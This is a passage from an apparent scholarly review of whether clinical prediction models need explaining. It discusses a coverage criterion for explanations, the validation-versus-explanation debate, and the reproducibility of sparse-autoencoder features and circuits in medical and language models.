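AsymMirai has one readable step on top of an unreadable encoder, so it is hard to say whether the model as a whole counts as explained. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, propose a criterion for deciding this. They treat a model as a graph whose nodes are calculations and whose connections show where each result goes. An analyst divides the graph into subgraphs and annotates each one with a hypothesis about what it does and evidence for that hypothesis. Further annotations state how the parts combine, first into groups and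 then into the whole model.

The explanation is complete when every node belongs to an annotated subgraph (structural coverage) and every combination has its own annotation (compositional coverage). A model is explainable if such an explanation exists, and explained once someone has produced it. Merry and colleagues offer this as a sufficient condition, so a model that doesn't meet it could still be explainable in some other way. The evidence concerns only what the model does, so a fully explained model can still be wrong about patients.

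They demonstrate the criterion on PREDICT, which about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use to estimate the risk of heart disease and stroke over five years. It is a Cox regression with 12 predictors and three interactions, fitted separately for women and men on 401,752 patients:

$$\text{risk} = 1 - S_0^{\,\exp(\eta)}$$

*S*<sub>0</sub> is the chance that a patient with average measurements and no special risk factors stays free of disease for five years, and η is a weighted sum of the patient's predictors. Raising *e* to a predictor's weight gives its hazard ratio, the factor by which it multiplies the rate of disease. The table shows three of the annotations, with the one for smoking split into two rows:

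| Part of the model | Hypothesis | Evidence (women / men) |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Each year raises risk by 7–8% | Hazard ratio 1.078 / 1.070 |
| Current smoking | Raises risk by 66–86% | Hazard ratio 1.86 / 1.66 |
| Former smoking | Raises risk by 15–25% | Hazard ratio 1.09 / 1.08 |
| Whole model | Four groups of predictors add up inside η | The model's equation |

The last row is necessary because the separate effects don't determine the total. For a woman with average measurements, *S*<sub>0</sub> is 0.9832, so her risk is 1.7%. Smoking multiplies her rate of disease by 1.86, and diabetes at the average age multiplies it by 1.72. Because the weights add inside the exponent, the two ratios multiply to 3.2, and her risk is 5.3%. If the model added the two increases instead, the factor would be 2.58 and her risk 4.3%.

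The third row mistakenly gives an increase of 15% to 25%, but hazard ratios of 1.09 and 1.08 mean an increase of 8% to 9%. The annotation that combines age, ethnicity, deprivation and family history also describes all of their coefficients as statistically significant, although the annotation for family history reports no significant effect in women. Merry and colleagues drafted the annotations with a language model and then checked them by hand. Both errors are easy to correct, and readers can find them only because each hypothesis appears next to its evidence. But the paper's criterion for a complete explanation requires every annotation to be valid, so the published explanation of this 12-predictor model does not yet meet it.

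### Full coverage of a large network

Some models fail the criterion even though every part is simple. Merry and colleagues consider a regression with 10,000 inputs. Anyone can annotate each coefficient, but telling a doctor that 10,000 effects add up doesn't give them a useful picture of the model. The explanation works only if the inputs fall into meaningful groups, as PREDICT's do.

For ordinary neural networks, they argue that the difficulty lies in finding the parts. The structure of a fully connected network doesn't show where to draw the boundaries, while that of a sparse network like P-NET does. The number of possible subgraphs doesn't explain the difficulty by itself. Even a tiny network with layers of 4, 16, 16 and 1 nodes has 336 connections and therefore 2<sup>336</sup> possible subgraphs, about 10<sup>101</sup>, but a regression with 336 inputs has exactly as many subsets of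 connections and is easy to divide up.

If its feed-forward blocks have the usual width, CLMBR-T-Base has 36,864 units in them. At one hour per unit to write and test a hypothesis, a full-time analyst would need about 20 years to annotate them, and the attention blocks and the token table would remain. Because of superposition, many units might not fit any single clear hypothesis. Language models could draft the annotations, but someone would have to check them, and even a 1% error rate would leave about 370 false annotations.

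Annotating sparse features instead of units would make the hypotheses easier to write, but structural coverage would be incomplete because whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct would have no annotation. The analyst would also have to explain how thousands of features in one layer produce those in the next.

Merry and colleagues allow for partial explanations, for example of 90% of a model's structure, but warn that it is hard to know beforehand which part matters most. For a large clinical model, a more realistic goal might be to explain the whole pathway to one prediction, such as the risk of intensive care. Even that would require evidence that the rest of the network has little effect on the prediction.

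### What built-in functions cost

The usual objection to the second position is that restricted models predict less well, and the evidence for this is mixed. AsymMirai's AUC is 0.04 to 0.05 lower than that of the unrestricted model, which means it ranks four or five more pairs of women in every 100 in the wrong order. ShifaMind predicts almost as well as an unrestricted model, but its concepts restrict it very little.

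Networks whose connections follow known biology have performed better than unrestricted ones. Elmarakeby and colleagues found that P-NET had a higher average AUC than a fully connected network with the same number of parameters, regardless of the number of training patients. *Exploring Mechanisms and Biomarkers of Breast Cancer Invasion and Migration* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes GPC-Net, which connects genes to biological pathways and then to the chemical compounds in them. GPC-Net separated more from less malignant breast tumours with an AUC of 0.87, higher than that of a fully connected network. Its AUC was 0.74 on 200 external samples that lacked one of its four types of input.

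These successes may not carry over to larger models. P-NET's advantage was statistically significant only with 500 or fewer training patients. Built-in knowledge can make up for some of what a network can't learn from scarce data, but CLMBR-T-Base was trained on 2.57 million patients. None of these comparisons involves a health-record foundation model, so it is unknown how building clinical functions into one would affect its performance.

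Fixed concepts can also exclude features that medicine has not yet named. The CT feature that Holland and colleagues linked to dozens of later diagnoses has no settled clinical meaning, and a bottleneck made only of known concepts could not have represented it, except perhaps through leakage. Similarly, P-NET can suggest a new role for a known gene, as it did for MDM4, but it can't use a connection between genes and biological pathways missing from its database. Elmarakeby and colleagues acknowledge that it depends on the quality of those records.

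The objection is weaker against AsymMirai. Radiologists already use the term "asymmetry" in their standard reporting system, but Donnelly and colleagues say that their measure is related, not equivalent, to it. They were able to specify what the component computes without having a clinical name for the result, although they got the idea only from Mirai's response to mirrored images.

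## The case for judging the model by its predictions alone

Many clinical researchers and philosophers of medicine don't accept that somebody needs to know what a prediction model's parts do. Analysts who look for clinical functions in a trained model, and developers who build them in, assume that somebody does. In *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025) describe prediction models as tools for doctors and patients, and put the quality of predictions for future patients first. Some hospitals already work this way. In Undark's *Unpacking the Black Box in Artificial Intelligence for Medicine*, the head of breast imaging at Massachusetts General Hospital reports that a deep learning model processes all of the hospital's 50,000 yearly screening mammograms and radiologists receive its results.

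Holm (2023) calls this position the Validation View in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*. Under this view, a doctor has good enough reason to use a model's output if the model has passed the tests of safety and reliability that medicine applies to drugs and devices. Holm defends the opposing Explanation View, under which the doctor also needs to understand why the model produced that output.

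### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

The philosopher Alex John London gave the best-known argument for this position in 2019. Critics had complained that deep learning models are opaque, have no theory behind them and learn associations instead of causes. London replied that much of medicine has the same faults. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. They had good reason to prescribe these drugs because patients got better.

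London also argues that trusting a mechanism too early has harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because their theory of breast cancer implied that removing more tissue would prevent recurrence, until trials showed that the theory was wrong. Another trial tested high-dose beta-carotene and vitamin A in people at high risk of lung cancer. Researchers stopped it early because the people taking the supplements developed more cancer and died more often than the control group.

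These cases show that a plausible mechanism is a poor substitute for a trial. But knowing the mechanism could still be useful after a trial has succeeded, which is all that people who want to describe a model's layers need to claim.

London concludes that choosing a less accurate model because it is readable puts patients at risk. He writes that a blanket preference for simpler models is "a lethal prejudice" unless some other benefit makes up for that risk. But he does not think a high accuracy score is enough. He says developers should state the exact use for which they have tested a model and look for the conditions in which it fails. They should then compare it with current care in trials that measure patients' health, and keep auditing it after hospitals adopt it.

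### Reliability without transparency

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, give the position a philosophical basis, which they call computational reliabilism. A doctor can reasonably believe a result if it comes from a process that is usually right, even if nobody can follow the process. They take four signs of reliability from earlier work on computer simulations:

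- verification and validation, which compare the system's results with known solutions and with experimental data
- robustness analysis, which checks whether a result depends on arbitrary modelling choices
- the record of successful and failed uses
- the judgement of experts

Durán and Jongsma's main argument against relying on explanations is that it leads to a regress. Suppose a second program produces a heat map meant to show how a skin-cancer model works. The doctor needs a reason to believe the heat map, but the program that drew it may be as opaque as the cancer model. Durán and Jongsma make the same objection to audits that describe an algorithm by its functions, which is close to what analysts of layers and features do. They think such audits only move the problem to a higher level.

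The regress does apply to sparse autoencoders, which are themselves neural networks. But an analyst can test an autoencoder's features by intervention without understanding how the autoencoder works. She then judges it by its results, as reliabilists want doctors to judge the clinical model. Anyone who accepts a well-tested black box for diagnosis has no obvious reason to reject one for explanation. The objection then rests only on the poor performance of many descriptions in such tests, as in the warfarin experiment.

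In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) finds the theory too vague to guide a hospital. Under the theory's formal definition, a reliable system only has to be right more often than an unreliable one, and Durán and Jongsma set no minimum for accuracy or robustness. If the old model were right 55% of the time, a new one that was right 60% of the time could count as reliable.

They also waver about transparency. They say reliabilism doesn't require it, but later in the same article they call transparency necessary but not sufficient, and propose it as an additional sign of reliability. In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), they again call reliabilism a genuine alternative to transparency, but leave the list of signs open. Their view is easier to defend if it treats an explanation as one more piece of evidence about reliability, and descriptions of a model's layers could then count as evidence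 too.

Durán and Jongsma don't think trusting a prediction settles what a doctor should do. If a reliable model predicts that a premature baby will develop sepsis, one doctor may give antibiotics immediately, and another may wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both put the baby's safety first. Knowing which layer detected the risk wouldn't settle their disagreement.

### Three different objections to explanation

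Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues warned in 2021 that current methods offer "false hope" to doctors who want explanations of individual predictions. According to Holm, they accept that explanations can help developers build fair and reliable systems, but they advise doctors not to use them to justify a decision about a particular patient. They prefer thorough validation in many populations, with evidence that patients' health improves and that marginalised groups don't bear more of the harm.

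The case against explanation combines three claims: that explanation is unnecessary, that present methods of explaining models fail, and that explanations can mislead. A person can hold any of these claims without the others, and each needs different evidence.

Explanation is unnecessary, even if a perfect one is available. Holm objects that doctors and patients are supposed to make decisions together. He discusses a case where an opaque model recommends that a woman with breast cancer have both breasts removed. Her doctor can tell her that the model is very accurate but not why it ranks this option above the others. Durán and Jongsma would answer that the model should list several suitable treatments with their risks, so that the patient can choose by her own values. But a list doesn't explain why one treatment is likely to work better. She probably wants a medical reason, such as a high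 chance of a second tumour. A description of the model's layer 6 would give her one only if the layer's features had clinical names and reflected the causes of her disease.

**Present methods fail.** Grote describes an experiment by Julius Adebayo and colleagues (2018) on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a prediction. They compared maps for trained networks with maps for networks that had random parameters or had learned from shuffled labels. The maps often hardly changed, so those maps can't have depended on what the trained network had learned. Later researchers found the same problem in medical images. Even an accurate map shows only which part of the image influenced the prediction, so a doctor who sees a highlighted patch of lung may assume that the model responded to whatever she would have noticed there. *Explainability and Trust in Deep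 Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, still lists instability and limited fidelity among the failings of current methods. Better methods could overturn this claim, however, and it applies less to features that analysts have tested by intervention.

**A completely accurate explanation of a model can still give a doctor the wrong idea about a disease.** Carriero and colleagues showed this with simulated patients, for whom they had set the causes of kidney disease themselves. They trained a model on 20,000 patients and tested it on 100,000 more. It had an AUC of 0.80, and its predicted risks matched the outcomes well. They then calculated SHAP values.

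| Predictor | Its role in the simulation | Its role in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking | Causes kidney disease by raising blood pressure | Least important predictor |
| Age | Raises the risk | Older patients get lower risks |
| Insulin prescription | No effect | Most important predictor, raises the predicted risk |

The model gave smoking little weight because its data already showed who had high blood pressure. It wrongly linked older age to lower risk because all the patients were in hospital, where younger patients were more likely to have been admitted for kidney disease. Insulin was a proxy for diabetes, which the researchers had left out of the data. The SHAP values described the model correctly, but a doctor who took them as advice might stop a patient's insulin and do serious harm.

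Carriero and colleagues point out that this can happen with a fully transparent model too, so even a flawless description of a model's layers would carry the same risk. For example, the model could contain a real pathway from an insulin feature to a prediction of high kidney risk, and that pathway could still be useless as a guide to treatment.

London discusses a well-known real case that is harder to assign to one side. Rich Caruana and colleagues reported that a neural network gave pneumonia patients with asthma a lower risk of death than other patients, because hospitals had been sending patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment protected them. The researchers preferred a more transparent model, which they could correct. London replies that the network's prediction was right for patients who receive the usual care, and that the mistake would be to use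 it to decide who needs that care. He is right about the prediction. But an AUC calculated at the same hospitals would not have revealed the danger, whereas anyone who saw how the model treated asthma would have known to restrict its use.

### The evidence that would replace an explanation

Developers who don't explain a model have to test it more thoroughly, including at hospitals that supplied none of the training data, which is called external validation. The AUC measures only how well the model ranks patients by risk, so a hospital also needs to check calibration, or whether the predicted risks match how often the outcome occurs. Among patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20 in 100 should have the outcome.

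Poor calibration may be simple to repair. Suppose 10% of the patients in the training data had the outcome, but only 5% of those at a new hospital do. If patients with the outcome otherwise look the same at both places, and so do patients without it, a statistician can correct every prediction by adjusting its odds:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{0.05/0.95}{0.10/0.90} \approx 0.47 \times \text{old odds}$$

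A predicted risk of 30% has odds of 0.43. The corrected odds are 0.20, which is a risk of 17%. In the risk formula for CLMBR-T-Base, this correction is the same as lowering the constant *b* by 0.75. The statistician changes one number without needing to know what any layer does. But if doctors at the new hospital order troponin tests for different reasons, no single correction will repair the predictions.

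Good average results can also hide errors in smaller groups. Suppose a model predicts an average risk of 10% for each of two groups. In one group, 64 of 800 patients have the outcome (8%), and in the other, 36 of 200 do (18%). Overall, 100 of the 1,000 patients have the outcome, so the model looks perfectly calibrated even though it underestimates the smaller group's risk by almost half.

Even a well-calibrated model may not help patients, because doctors may ignore it or have no effective treatment to offer. *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, a 2026 editorial, treats accurate predictions, faithful explanations and benefit to patients as separate properties that each need their own evaluation. Only a trial that compares care with and without the model can measure the benefit directly.

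Such trials were rare when philosophers made these arguments. *Randomised Controlled Trials in Medical AI* (Genin and Grote, 2021) found that researchers had completed only a handful, and that most studies of medical AI used old data outside the clinic and measured substitutes for the outcomes that matter to patients. Most health-record foundation models have no published record of use in care, so they would fail London's standard for now, even if a hospital did not need to understand their layers.

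### Testing the drug analogy

CLMBR-T-Base has the same parameters in every hospital, just as a lithium tablet contains the same compound, but the data the model receives vary because hospitals differ in their patients, their codes and the tests their doctors order. Grote argues that trial results for a model are therefore less likely than those for a drug to hold elsewhere, even at another hospital in the same city. He cites a model for diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during development but could not grade many images taken at a hospital in Thailand because of poor lighting. Grote acknowledges that philosophers also dispute how far drug trial results apply to new patients.

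In *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (2026), Ratti and Zuchowski reply that the useful comparison is between methods of testing, not between a model and a molecule. A molecule treats a disease only at a suitable dose, in suitable patients and alongside suitable care. Drug researchers spend years finding these conditions, and doctors use the results to judge whether a drug suits a particular patient. Ratti and Zuchowski want developers to assemble a similar record for each model, which they call a learning ensemble. It would describe the data, equipment, users and uses for which the developers built the model, and the performance measures they chose. A hospital with different scanners would then know that the published results might not apply to it.

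This preserves much of the analogy, but such a record helps only if it lists the right conditions. Drug researchers know from long experience to check age, dose and kidney function. An image model might depend on a text marker in the corner of an X-ray, which nobody would think to record. Ratti and Zuchowski give the example of a model that detects Covid-19 partly from loss of smell. The model gets worse as the virus mutates and this symptom becomes rarer, but its developers can anticipate this only if they know that the model uses the symptom.

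### Early warnings and cheap monitoring

Real models have had hidden faults of this kind. Grote cites work by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) on models that detected Covid-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many of these models relied on text markers, the edges of the image or the position of the patient's shoulders. *Causality in Explainable AI*, from the British research group CHAI, includes a brain scan that a model correctly classified as showing a tumour. This would count as a success in the model's accuracy score, but a tool called ReX showed that the model had used the eyeball instead of the tumour.

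These cases support looking for explanations, but they are weaker support for describing layers. ReX treats the model as a black box and finds the parts of the image that matter without examining the model's layers.

Supporters of the Validation View can also reply that testing the X-ray models at hospitals with different markers would probably have exposed the fault. After deployment, a hospital can check the incoming data every week without waiting for outcomes or examining the model's internals. For example, Hegselmann and colleagues could match only 16% of UK Biobank's codes to the vocabulary of CLMBR-T-Base, a problem that can be detected with a simple count.

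However, checking inputs produces false alarms. The model uses 26,249 codes, and a weekly test of each code's frequency, at a threshold of 1 in 1,000, would flag about 26 of them by chance. An analyst who knew which codes strongly affect the predictions could ignore most of these flags. Descriptions of the model's internals might identify the influential codes, but SHAP might also do so with less work.

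Monitoring outcomes is more direct but can be slow. Suppose a model predicts an average readmission risk of 5%, and the true rate rises to 7%. A hospital would need about 1,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance threshold. At 50 discharges a week, that takes 20 weeks, plus a month for the last readmissions to occur. For a model like Mirai, the first complete results on five-year risk take five years, so an early warning from inside the model would be far more useful than it would be for readmissions.

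Treatment can also make an accurate model look wrong. Suppose a model correctly predicts a 30% risk for each of 100 patients, and its alerts lead doctors to a treatment that halves the risk. Only 15 patients have the outcome, so the model seems to have overestimated. If the hospital then lowers the predictions, later patients may miss the treatment. *Beyond P-Values* (2026) argues that evidence about clinical AI should be a continuing assessment of uncertainty and risk instead of a single finding that a system works. That is sensible, but the assessment also has to separate the model's errors from the effects of acting on its predictions. Describing the model's layers wouldn't do this, but a trial that randomly withheld some alerts could.

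Grote argues that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work at new hospitals, since developers could also train it on more varied data or remove misleading information. He doubts that either remedy is enough by itself, because medical datasets are often small and contain too many possible shortcuts. He considers internal checks useful but no guarantee of stable performance. In one example, the developers of a model for acute kidney injury tested whether it could predict known markers of the condition, and set the weights of individual variables to zero to see what changed.

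An experiment could test whether descriptions of a model's features and pathways give earlier warning of its failures. Two teams would take the same model to several new hospitals and predict where it would fail before anyone saw the outcomes. One team would have only the input data and earlier test results, while the other would also have the descriptions. If the descriptions repeatedly led to earlier warnings without more false alarms, reliabilists would have a reason to want them by their own standards. If they didn't, the case for describing layers would have to rest on other uses, such as finding new signs of disease. Grote's doubts about trials would weaken if a model brought similar benefits at many hospitals, and grow if the benefits varied widely. None of these results would answer Holm's objection, which concerns what a doctor owes a patient when they make a decision together.

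## Do the described parts belong to the model or to the method?

A hospital that used a model's features as an early warning would want a second analyst to find the same features. In FlatASCEND, only 21% of the layer 6 features had a close match in each of three autoencoders. The model may have a definite set of features that the autoencoders had too little training to find. Or there may be no single correct set, in which case better training won't make analysts agree.

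### Six heart-signal models

A fair comparison of models has to hold fixed the number of features in an autoencoder's dictionary and the number active at once, because both affect the results. *ECG-InterpBench* (Duan and Qiu, 2026) holds both fixed across six foundation models that process electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. All six use vectors of 768 numbers, like CLMBR-T-Base. Five have 12 layers available for study, and one, CSFM, has six. The benchmark doesn't list parameter counts, but the earlier calculation gives about 85 million for the layers of a 12-layer transformer of this width.

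They trained 450 autoencoders in total, using five depths in each model, five dictionary sizes from 768 to 24,576 features, and three random seeds. Each had an average of 96 active features per recording. The main dataset, PTB-XL, contains 21,799 ECGs, and the 3,325 test recordings came from patients who were not in the training data.

The benchmark measures reconstruction, access to clinical concepts through single features, and reproducibility between seeds. Duan and Qiu measured reconstruction as explained variance. For access to concepts, they took 49 ECG measurements, such as heart rate or the width of the main spike, and found the feature that correlated most strongly with each one in the training data. They then measured that feature's correlation in the test patients. For reproducibility, they took up to 256 of the most active features from each seed, paired them one to one between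 seeds, and calculated the average cosine similarity. They also measured how far the two sets of features span the same subspace. The subspace a set spans contains every vector that one can build by adding up multiples of its features.

The two reproducibility columns in the table come from repeating the whole experiment on 100,000 ECGs from MIMIC-IV. Every number is an average over depths, dictionary sizes and seeds.

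| Model | Explained variance | Correlation of best single feature | Feature similarity across seeds | Subspace overlap across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARDIAC-FM | 0.936 | 0.331 | 0.366 | 0.718 |
| CSFM | 0.964 | 0.266 | 0.293 | 0.778 |
| ECG-FM | 0.940 | 0.331 | 0.378 | 0.702 |
| ECG-JEPA | 0.972 | 0.351 | 0.340 | 0.748 |
| HuBERT-ECG | 0.985 | 0.272 | 0.323 | 0.762 |
| ST-MEM | 0.916 | 0.314 | 0.348 | 0.760 |

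HuBERT-ECG has the best reconstruction but almost the worst access to clinical measurements. The same two models led on these measures in MIMIC-IV. Larger dictionaries didn't improve reconstruction. From the smallest to the largest, explained variance on PTB-XL fell slightly, from 0.968 to 0.948, while the share of features that were never active rose from 2% to 60%.

The individual features reproduced badly across seeds, with an average similarity of 0.29 to 0.38, when the usual cut-off for calling two features the same is 0.7. The subspaces agreed much better. They overlapped by 0.70 to 0.78, while two random 256-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space would overlap by about a third under the usual definition. The models rank in almost exactly opposite orders on the two measures, so those whose features reproduce relatively well tend to have subspaces that reproduce relatively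 poorly.

Duan and Qiu conclude that the subspace is the more stable unit for interpretation. They are probably right, because if a model's activations vary mostly along certain directions, any decent autoencoder has to cover them. But this is of limited help to a clinician, since nobody can give a 256-dimensional subspace a clinical name.

### How two correct dictionaries can disagree

Features can differ even when they span the same space. Suppose a health-record model stores the time of day of each event as a point on a circle, with midnight at (1, 0), 8 am at (−0.5, 0.87) and 4 pm at (−0.5, −0.87). If events occur evenly around the clock, no starting time fits the data better than another. One autoencoder may therefore learn features for midnight, 8 am and 4 pm, while another trained with a different seed may learn features for 4 am, noon and 8 pm.

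| Time of event | Activation | First autoencoder | Second autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midnight | (1, 0) | 1 × midnight | 1 × 4 am + 1 × 8 pm |
| 2 am | (0.87, 0.5) | 1.15 × midnight + 0.58 × 8 am | 1.15 × 4 am + 0.58 × 8 pm |
| 4 am | (0.5, 0.87) | 1 × midnight + 1 × 8 am | 1 × 4 am |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every time of day perfectly, using at most two features for each. Yet the cosine similarity between any feature and its nearest counterpart in the other dictionary is only 0.5, so by the usual test the dictionaries would have no features in common. Their subspace overlap would be 1, because both sets of features span the whole plane.

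An analyst with the first dictionary might report a feature for the morning ward round. That label would correctly describe when the feature is active, but the model doesn't treat 8 am as special. Many clinical quantities, such as kidney function or the severity of an infection, also vary continuously, and an autoencoder has to divide each one somewhere.

Something similar seems to happen in real networks. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the seed. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but many features reappeared nearly every time and a smaller group almost never did. The unstable features were concentrated in a subspace with fewer effective dimensions, and this subspace was much the same in every run.

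The unstable features also affected the model less. Switching them off hardly changed the reconstruction or GPT-2's predictions, even when the team switched off four times as many of them as stable features to make up for their lower activity. Labels for unstable features mentioned word fragments 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable features. Rerunning an autoencoder is therefore a useful way to filter features, since those that reappear are more likely to affect the model. Nobody has shown that the same split exists in a health-record model, where a rare feature might represent a rare disease.

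### What changes the number of features that come back

GPT-2's 75% is at the high end. In an earlier test, described in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on the sixth layer of Pythia 160M, an open language model. Both had 32,768 features and received the same text in the same order. The researchers counted a feature as shared only if its encoder and decoder weights both matched the same feature in the other autoencoder with a similarity of at least 0.7, and 42% of features met this standard. With nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the other eight.

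Some of these unshared features had good labels. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a language model could use that label to predict the feature's activity well. A sensible label is therefore poor evidence that a second analyst would find the same feature. Failing to find a feature is also poor evidence that a second analyst would miss it. Holland and colleagues found no single feature for protein in urine, but another seed might have produced one.

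The analyst's settings have a large effect on how reproducible the features are. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap with larger dictionaries and more active features, and more overlap with longer training. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of features were stable with 64 active at once, 56% with 128, and almost none with 256, even after a billion tokens of training. Allowing more active features is also the standard way to improve a reconstruction. It improved FlatASCEND's reconstructions but may have made the features harder to reproduce.

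The features an autoencoder finds also depend on how much data it is trained on. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. Reconstruction was close to its final quality after 5 million tokens, but at that point only 2% of the features in Gemma-2-2B matched those of the large run. After 50 million tokens, 29% did. An analyst who stopped training when the reconstruction looked good would have stopped long before the features settled. Clinical datasets are often small, so some of the feature instability in medical models may come from a shortage of data.

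The most optimistic evidence comes from Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that every activation is a sum of a few features from one fixed list. They prove that if inputs combine these features freely enough, any smaller dictionary that still reconstructs every activation exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many features at once, so the true list is the only efficient one. A dictionary too small to hold the whole list should recover the most common features first, so those features should persist as the dictionary grows.

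The tests used two models that turn a text into a single vector. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 features had a match in all five larger dictionaries, the largest of which had 131,072. Autoencoders trained on different kinds of text had 26% to 59% of their features in common, while a standard method without sparsity produced at most 15% shared features and usually none.

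These results can be reconciled with the seed experiments. A small dictionary mostly contains common features, and Paulo and Belrose also found more agreement between small dictionaries. Common features probably belong to the model in a fairly strong sense, while the many rare ones depend on the run. But the theory's assumptions are hard to meet in medicine. The time-of-day example violates them because a circle isn't a sum of a few separate features. Peng and colleagues also point out that no method can separate two features that always occur together, and many illnesses and their treatments nearly always do.

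### Random networks and plain probes

A feature that appears in every run may still reflect the data rather than anything the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025) tested for this by training autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random parameters. A large language model labeled 100 features per autoencoder, then used each label to judge which words in new text had activated the feature.

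In many settings the labels worked about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones, and the gap was narrower in larger models. As a control, the team gave a trained model fresh random noise in place of each word's vector, and the scores fell almost to chance. The labels probably work for random networks because these networks still give each word a recognisable vector. A feature that is active only for "warfarin" is easy to label, whether or not the network has learned anything about warfarin.

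The number of words that activated a feature did differ, growing from layer to layer in trained models but staying at one or a few in random ones. FlatASCEND's features also broadened with depth, which is probably better evidence of learning than the clinical plausibility of its troponin feature. It would take little effort to settle the question by analyzing a copy of FlatASCEND with random weights. Wesp and colleagues ran this control on an image model and found that the random network's features were far worse at identifying anatomy. The control seems to separate trained from random networks better when features are judged on how well they predict something than when they are judged only on how easy they are to label.

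Another baseline is the plain probe, which needs no autoencoder. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) is a case study comparing the two approaches on text. Duan and Qiu made the same comparison for the ECG models, using dictionaries of 6,144 features. The table averages their results over the six models.

| What predicts the ECG measurement | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Plain probe on all 768 original numbers | 0.72 |
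| Probe on all sparse features | 0.62 |
| Probe on the best 16 sparse features | 0.48 |
| Best single original number | 0.36 |
| Best single sparse feature | 0.30 |
| Best single feature from a random dictionary | 0.24 |

The sparse features did better than a dictionary of random directions, so the autoencoders found some real structure. But in all six models, the best of the 768 original numbers tracked heart rate better than the best of the 6,144 sparse features.

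The comparison slightly disadvantages sparse features because only 96 of 6,144 are active at a time. The average feature is therefore zero for more than 98% of recordings and can't track a quantity that varies in every patient. Sparse features did better in an intervention test. Duan and Qiu changed a few features, or a few of the original numbers, until a probe's reading of one measurement had moved by a set amount, then checked how far probe readings of unrelated measurements had moved. In ECG-JEPA, the unwanted change was 1.44 times the intended one with the original numbers and 0.69 times with sparse features. Sparse features did better in all five models that qualified for this test, though only 5 to 15 of the 49 measurements qualified in each. The test also used probes as the output, so it doesn't show what would happen to a diagnosis.

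### Several pathways for the same behaviour

Pathways have a similar problem. In the earlier model, a prediction depended on the larger of two features, *A* and *B*. An automatic search that removes connections one at a time could remove *A* first without changing the prediction, and would then have to keep *B*. If it started with *B*, it would keep *A*. Each result would correctly describe one way the model can make the prediction, but neither would describe the whole mechanism.

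In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied this question in five Pythia models using a simple copying task. Given a sequence such as A B C D, some other words, and then A B C again, the model should continue with D. They searched for circuits with ACDC, which applies activation patching to one connection at a time and drops the connection if the output hardly changes. They ran ACDC three times on each model for each of five word sets (common words, rare words, two groups in between and a mixture), which produced 75 circuits.

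They measured agreement with the Jaccard index, *J*, which is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The last column gives the share of each circuit that also appears in the other, calculated as 2*J*/(1 + *J*), which holds for two circuits of equal size.

| Model | Possible connections | Average share kept | *J*, repeated runs on the same word group | Share of each circuit in common |
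|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 1,324 | 30.9% | 0.795 | 89% |
| Pythia 160M | 11,467 | 12.3% | 0.589 | 74% |
| Pythia 410M | 80,581 | 4.4% | 0.446 | 62% |
| Pythia 1B | 10,009 | 9.1% | 0.478 | 65% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 80,581 | 2.8% | 0.385 | 56% |

Nearly half of each circuit changed when the team drew new words of the same kind. The search was still far from arbitrary, because two random circuits in the largest model would share only about 3% of their connections. Circuits for rare and common words differed slightly more than circuits for two samples of the same kind. Without this comparison, the difference could easily have been mistaken for evidence that the model handles rare words by a separate mechanism.

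The team tested that idea by adding the connections found for only one group of words to those found for every group. The extra connections improved accuracy on the other groups 81% to 97% as much as on their own group, so they weren't specialised. Connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. To check that the method could detect a real difference, the team also trained small networks to follow two separate rules, and the method found separate circuits.

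Their results also cast doubt on how researchers usually score circuits. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, including connections that the search had removed. This raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. A clinical pathway tested with all those outgoing connections kept could look complete even if most of the computation happens outside it.

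Makou and colleagues cite a starker result from Méloux and colleagues (2025), who searched very small networks exhaustively and found many circuits that reproduced the same behaviour without error. Each circuit also had several valid interpretations.

Different circuits can still reflect real differences in what a model does. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, divided addition problems into 64 types by the number of digits in each operand, and scored every connection in Gemma-2-2B by how much removing it changed performance. The types fell into about five groups. Problems with a longer first number needed different connections from problems with a longer second number, although order shouldn't matter in addition. Accuracy also differed by more than 20 points between some of these mirror-image types. However, Makou and colleagues note that Sun didn't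 test whether a circuit for one type works on another. An analyst who found different pathways for sepsis in young and old patients would need to test whether each group's pathway works on the other before telling doctors that the model treats the two groups differently.

### Dictionaries trained only on medicine

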